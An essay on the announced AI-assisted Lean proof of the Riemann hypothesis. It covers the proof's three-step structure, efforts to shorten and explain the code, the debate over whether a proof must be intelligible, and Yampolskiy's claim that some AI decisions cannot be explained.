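Readers began by looking for the main divisions of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas, maps fourteen components and summarizes the argument in three steps. These steps concern a weighted count of the primes. Each prime, or power of a prime, *n* up to a limit *y* contributes

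Λ(*n*)(*y*/*n* − 1),

where Λ(*n*) is the natural logarithm of the prime. The expected total is *y* log *y* − (1 + γ)*y*, where γ is about 0.577. For *y* = 10, the numbers that count are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. Their total is 9.11 and the expected total is 7.25, a difference of 1.86. A constant, log 2π, accounts for 1.84 of this and leaves 0.02. If the hypothesis is true, what is left can never be much more than 0.046√*y*, or 0.15 when *y* is 10.

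If the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.7, the remainder would swing above and below zero by amounts that grow like *y*^0.7, eventually exceeding any multiple of √*y*. The first step of the proof sets an upper limit, only slightly larger than √*y*, on certain combinations of such counts. The limit holds over long stretches that begin as far out as one likes. The second step shows that a zero with real part above ½ would break this limit. The third step uses a symmetry of the zeta function. Any zero with real part 0.3 would have a partner with real part 0.7, so ruling out zeros to the right of the line also rules them out to the left.

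Specialists already understood the second and third steps well. Nearly all the difficulty is in the upper limit, which depends on chains of "theta lifts", a standard construction that turns one highly symmetric function into another. The atlas therefore shows readers which part of the proof to study but does not explain it.

Rubinstein (2026) went further in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 164-page guide to the proof for the zeta function, which he wrote with the help of Claude and two other AI systems and posted the day after the release. A second version, a day later, had 265 pages. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, and that inequality from thirteen further statements in the language of classical number theory, none of which it fully proves. A number theorist who reads it can see how the hypothesis follows from these statements, but has to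 rely on the Lean code for their proofs.

A guide like this may also fail to describe the proof that the computers checked. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about an earlier AI result, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. They found that its Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, so the kernel's acceptance of the Lean proof gave readers no reason to trust the written argument.

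### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Other volunteers tried to shorten the Lean code itself. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that deleting everything the final theorems did not use would have removed only about 8% of the code, and that the reduced version never compiled. The volunteers also found that the final argument took up just 6.6% of the proof. The rest developed the tools that argument needed, including many established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean.

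Rewriting worked far better than deleting. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released two new versions that prove the same five theorems. The compact one has about 76,000 lines of code, less than half a percent of the original. The readable one has about 300,000 lines, with documentation and a guide for readers, whereas the original had almost no comments. An ordinary computer can build the compact version in an hour or two, and Rubinstein confirmed that it passed all the checks.

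At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, a person would need about 16 years to read the original, but less than a month to read the compact version. Jay estimates that the compact version would fill fewer than 1,300 ordinary pages. That estimate relies on the figure of 250,000 pages, and Alpöge's corrected figure gives about 300 instead. Neither estimate is reliable, because a line of tightly written code may need far more explanation than a line of the original.

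Shortening the proof showed that more than 99% of its original length was unnecessary for proving the theorem, but not that 99% of the difficulty had gone. Sernau and colleagues made the version for readers four times as long as the one they wrote to be short, presumably because readers need steps that the kernel doesn't.

Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests a better measure, the size of a proof relative to a library of shared definitions and theorems. A proof that mentions a "group" does not have to define groups again, so the word adds almost nothing to its length. This fits what we know about understanding as compression, and it explains why the original seemed so enormous, since much of it was building a library. But a shared definition shortens a proof only for readers who have learned it. Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying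 that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and few people know all of that.

The newest attempt at a readable account, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), appeared on 2 December. It builds on the work of Sernau and Rubinstein and gives a short derivation from an average of a weighted sum over certain primes, sampled only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. Like earlier accounts, it does not derive the essential arithmetic bound. The accounts written for people have become much shorter, but they still stop roughly where the atlas locates the difficulty.

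Two weeks is a short time to digest a proof of this size, and mathematicians had already begun to teach what they knew. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, discuss it.

### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

Some philosophers think the Lean files lack something a proof must have. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians must be able to understand a proof and share it. A proof in their sense lets people follow the argument and see for themselves why they should believe the theorem, without relying on anyone's word. It also contains ideas that others can use.

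They admit that ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes. On the day Alpöge released his files, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that set out to prove the same result. Torres recounts that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. The draft was written for people to read and share, but that did not guarantee that it was correct. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems.

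Many mathematicians, however, are willing to accept the result first and understand it later. The Lean and Mathlib communities said they were fully confident in the proof and looked forward to work explaining its new ideas. Torres cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who considers a Lean certificate the strongest check available but expects distilling the ideas to take years.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because hardly anyone in it thinks certainty is enough. Until recently, mathematicians usually got certainty and understanding from the same document, and De Toffoli and Duede want to reserve the word "proof" for a document that offers both. Their point about taking someone's word has lost some force since the rewriting, because anyone with an ordinary computer can now run the checks. They depend on a machine, much as an astronomer depends on a telescope, but they don't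 need to take Anthropic's word for anything. De Toffoli and Duede's point about ideas is stronger, because running a checker gives a mathematician no ideas to use on the next problem.

The American mathematician William Thurston held a similar view of what proofs are for. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes him as saying, "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis agrees, and says that the hard part of one of his own best theorems was finding the definitions that made it easy to state, after which the proof took only a few pages.

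One example Thurston had in mind was the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. They showed that any smallest map needing five colors would contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries. For each arrangement, the computer confirmed that a four-coloring of a smaller map could be turned into one for the whole map, so no such smallest map exists. Nobody could check all the cases by hand. Thurston thought the controversy that followed reflected a desire to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubt about it.

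Later work removed the remaining doubt. In the 1990s four mathematicians reduced the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof assistant could check. But after fifty years, nobody has found a proof without a long list of cases. The precedent therefore supports trusting the checkers more than it supports hoping that understanding will always follow. The Riemann proof is more likely to be understood, because its length fell by more than 99% in five days and much of what remains is established theory.

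### Why it is true, how the proof works and how Claude found it

People who ask for an explanation of the Riemann proof may want to know how the proof works, why the theorem is true, or how somebody discovered it. These questions have different answers even for a simple theorem. The first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. To prove this, we can check that the rule holds for the first odd number, and that adding the next one, 2*n* + 1, turns *n*² into (*n* + 1)². This proof is easy to follow, but a picture comes closer to showing why the theorem is true. In the picture, each odd number of pebbles forms an L-shaped border that turns a square into the next larger square. Neither the proof nor the picture shows how somebody discovered the rule, perhaps by adding up a few cases and recognizing the totals.

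The best candidate for a reason why the Riemann hypothesis is true comes from a related problem about the number of points on certain curves. The Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov's method is to construct a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every point being counted. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at each point, there can be at most ten points. According to Maier, Alpöge described the new proof as a descendant of this method. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero, and the decisive idea was to imitate one with a chain of theta lifts, whose length grows like the square root of the length of the prime sum. If the comparison holds up, readers may come to see the limit on the primes as another consequence of the limit on how many repeated zeros a function can have.

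A mathematician who understands the proof should be able to adapt it. The files cover Dirichlet L-functions but not the broader families where mathematicians expect the hypothesis to hold. Extending the argument to one of those families, or explaining exactly where it fails, would be better evidence of understanding than repeating its steps.

Much less is known about how Claude found the proof. Alpöge guided the work for weeks and combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and he credits Claude with the decisive suggestion about the chain. His note includes a timeline, but Claude compiled it afterwards, and Alpöge warned that his summary of the parts he knew least might make no sense. Even a full record of their messages would not show what happened inside the network to make Claude write what it did. Claude's own account could not establish that either, as the example of adding 36 and 59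 showed.

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador compares the approach to the way the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, by searching far more widely than a person could. He bases this on an automatic analysis of how many fields of mathematics the proof draws on. But a finished proof is weak evidence about the search that led to it, because someone who tried a million routes could write the same proof as someone who saw the right one immediately.

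Zador also reports that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. Every term in the files is ultimately defined in terms of Mathlib, so people have the words to define every concept in the proof. Claude may still have relied on machine concepts when deciding what to try, and these would leave no trace in the files.

### Yampolskiy's argument that some decisions cannot be explained

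The Riemann proof offers a test of a claim Yampolskiy (2019) makes in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, that some decisions by superhuman systems cannot be explained in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. He supports the claim with one argument about compression and another about proofs.

The compression argument begins with a network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide on a loan. The applicant would learn nothing from a complete report of its calculation, and a report of only the two most important facts would leave out 98 others that contributed. Yampolskiy says that a useful explanation must be shorter than the whole model without losing anything relevant, and that this is not always possible. There are 1,048,576 strings of twenty 0s and 1s but only 2,047 strings of ten or fewer, so at most about one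 in 500 of the twenty-digit strings can have a description at least ten digits shorter.

The counting is correct but, like Pierucci and colleagues' count of possible concepts, it mostly concerns random cases. The adding network and the shortened Riemann proof were far from random. An explanation of one decision doesn't have to reproduce the whole model, either. Suppose the network refuses everyone who has no income, whatever the other 99 facts are. "You have no income" is a complete and accurate reason for the refusal, although it does not describe the calculation. For other applicants there may be no reason this short, but we can't work out from the counting argument how many such applicants there are.

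In his second argument, Yampolskiy treats the ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that the decision was correct. A chess program could explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. Since proofs can be arbitrarily long, some of these explanations will be too long for anyone to read through.

Mathematical logic supports him on this point. If a computable formula limited the length of a theorem's shortest proof, a computer could decide whether any given statement had a proof by checking every proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can do this. Some short theorems must therefore have no proof that a person could read in a lifetime. But a long proof found by a machine may not be the shortest one. Alpöge's 17 million lines, for example, turned out within a week not to be an unavoidably long explanation.

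Yampolskiy also thinks that people may not be intelligent enough to understand some explanations, even with unlimited time. He suggests a barrier at ideas that require an IQ above 250, because nobody has scored that high. But an IQ score ranks people against each other and does not measure how difficult an idea is. A patient person could check any single step of a formal proof with pencil and paper, because the kernel's rules are simple.

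A person can check every step of a proof and still lose track of the argument, like the child who could not follow a checkmate in four moves. To follow the argument, a reader needs the proof to divide into parts, each with a clear purpose and a result short enough to remember. At the top level, the Riemann proof divides well into an upper limit, a consequence and a symmetry. The four-color proof also has a clear plan, but it then splits into hundreds of cases that no known idea unites. Without such parts, even a proof well within Michie's limits on memory and calculation could be hard to learn. If some important proofs cannot be divided this way, Yampolskiy's argument is about more than length, but he does not show that any machine's decisions depend on such proofs.

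His comparison between explanations and proofs also applies only to some decisions. No proof could establish that an applicant will fail to repay a loan, so the ideal explanation he describes does not exist for most decisions that affect people. Where a proof does exist, it shows that the decision was right, but the system may have reached it in some other way. When KataGo let its ring of stones die, no proof of correctness could exist, because the move was a mistake.
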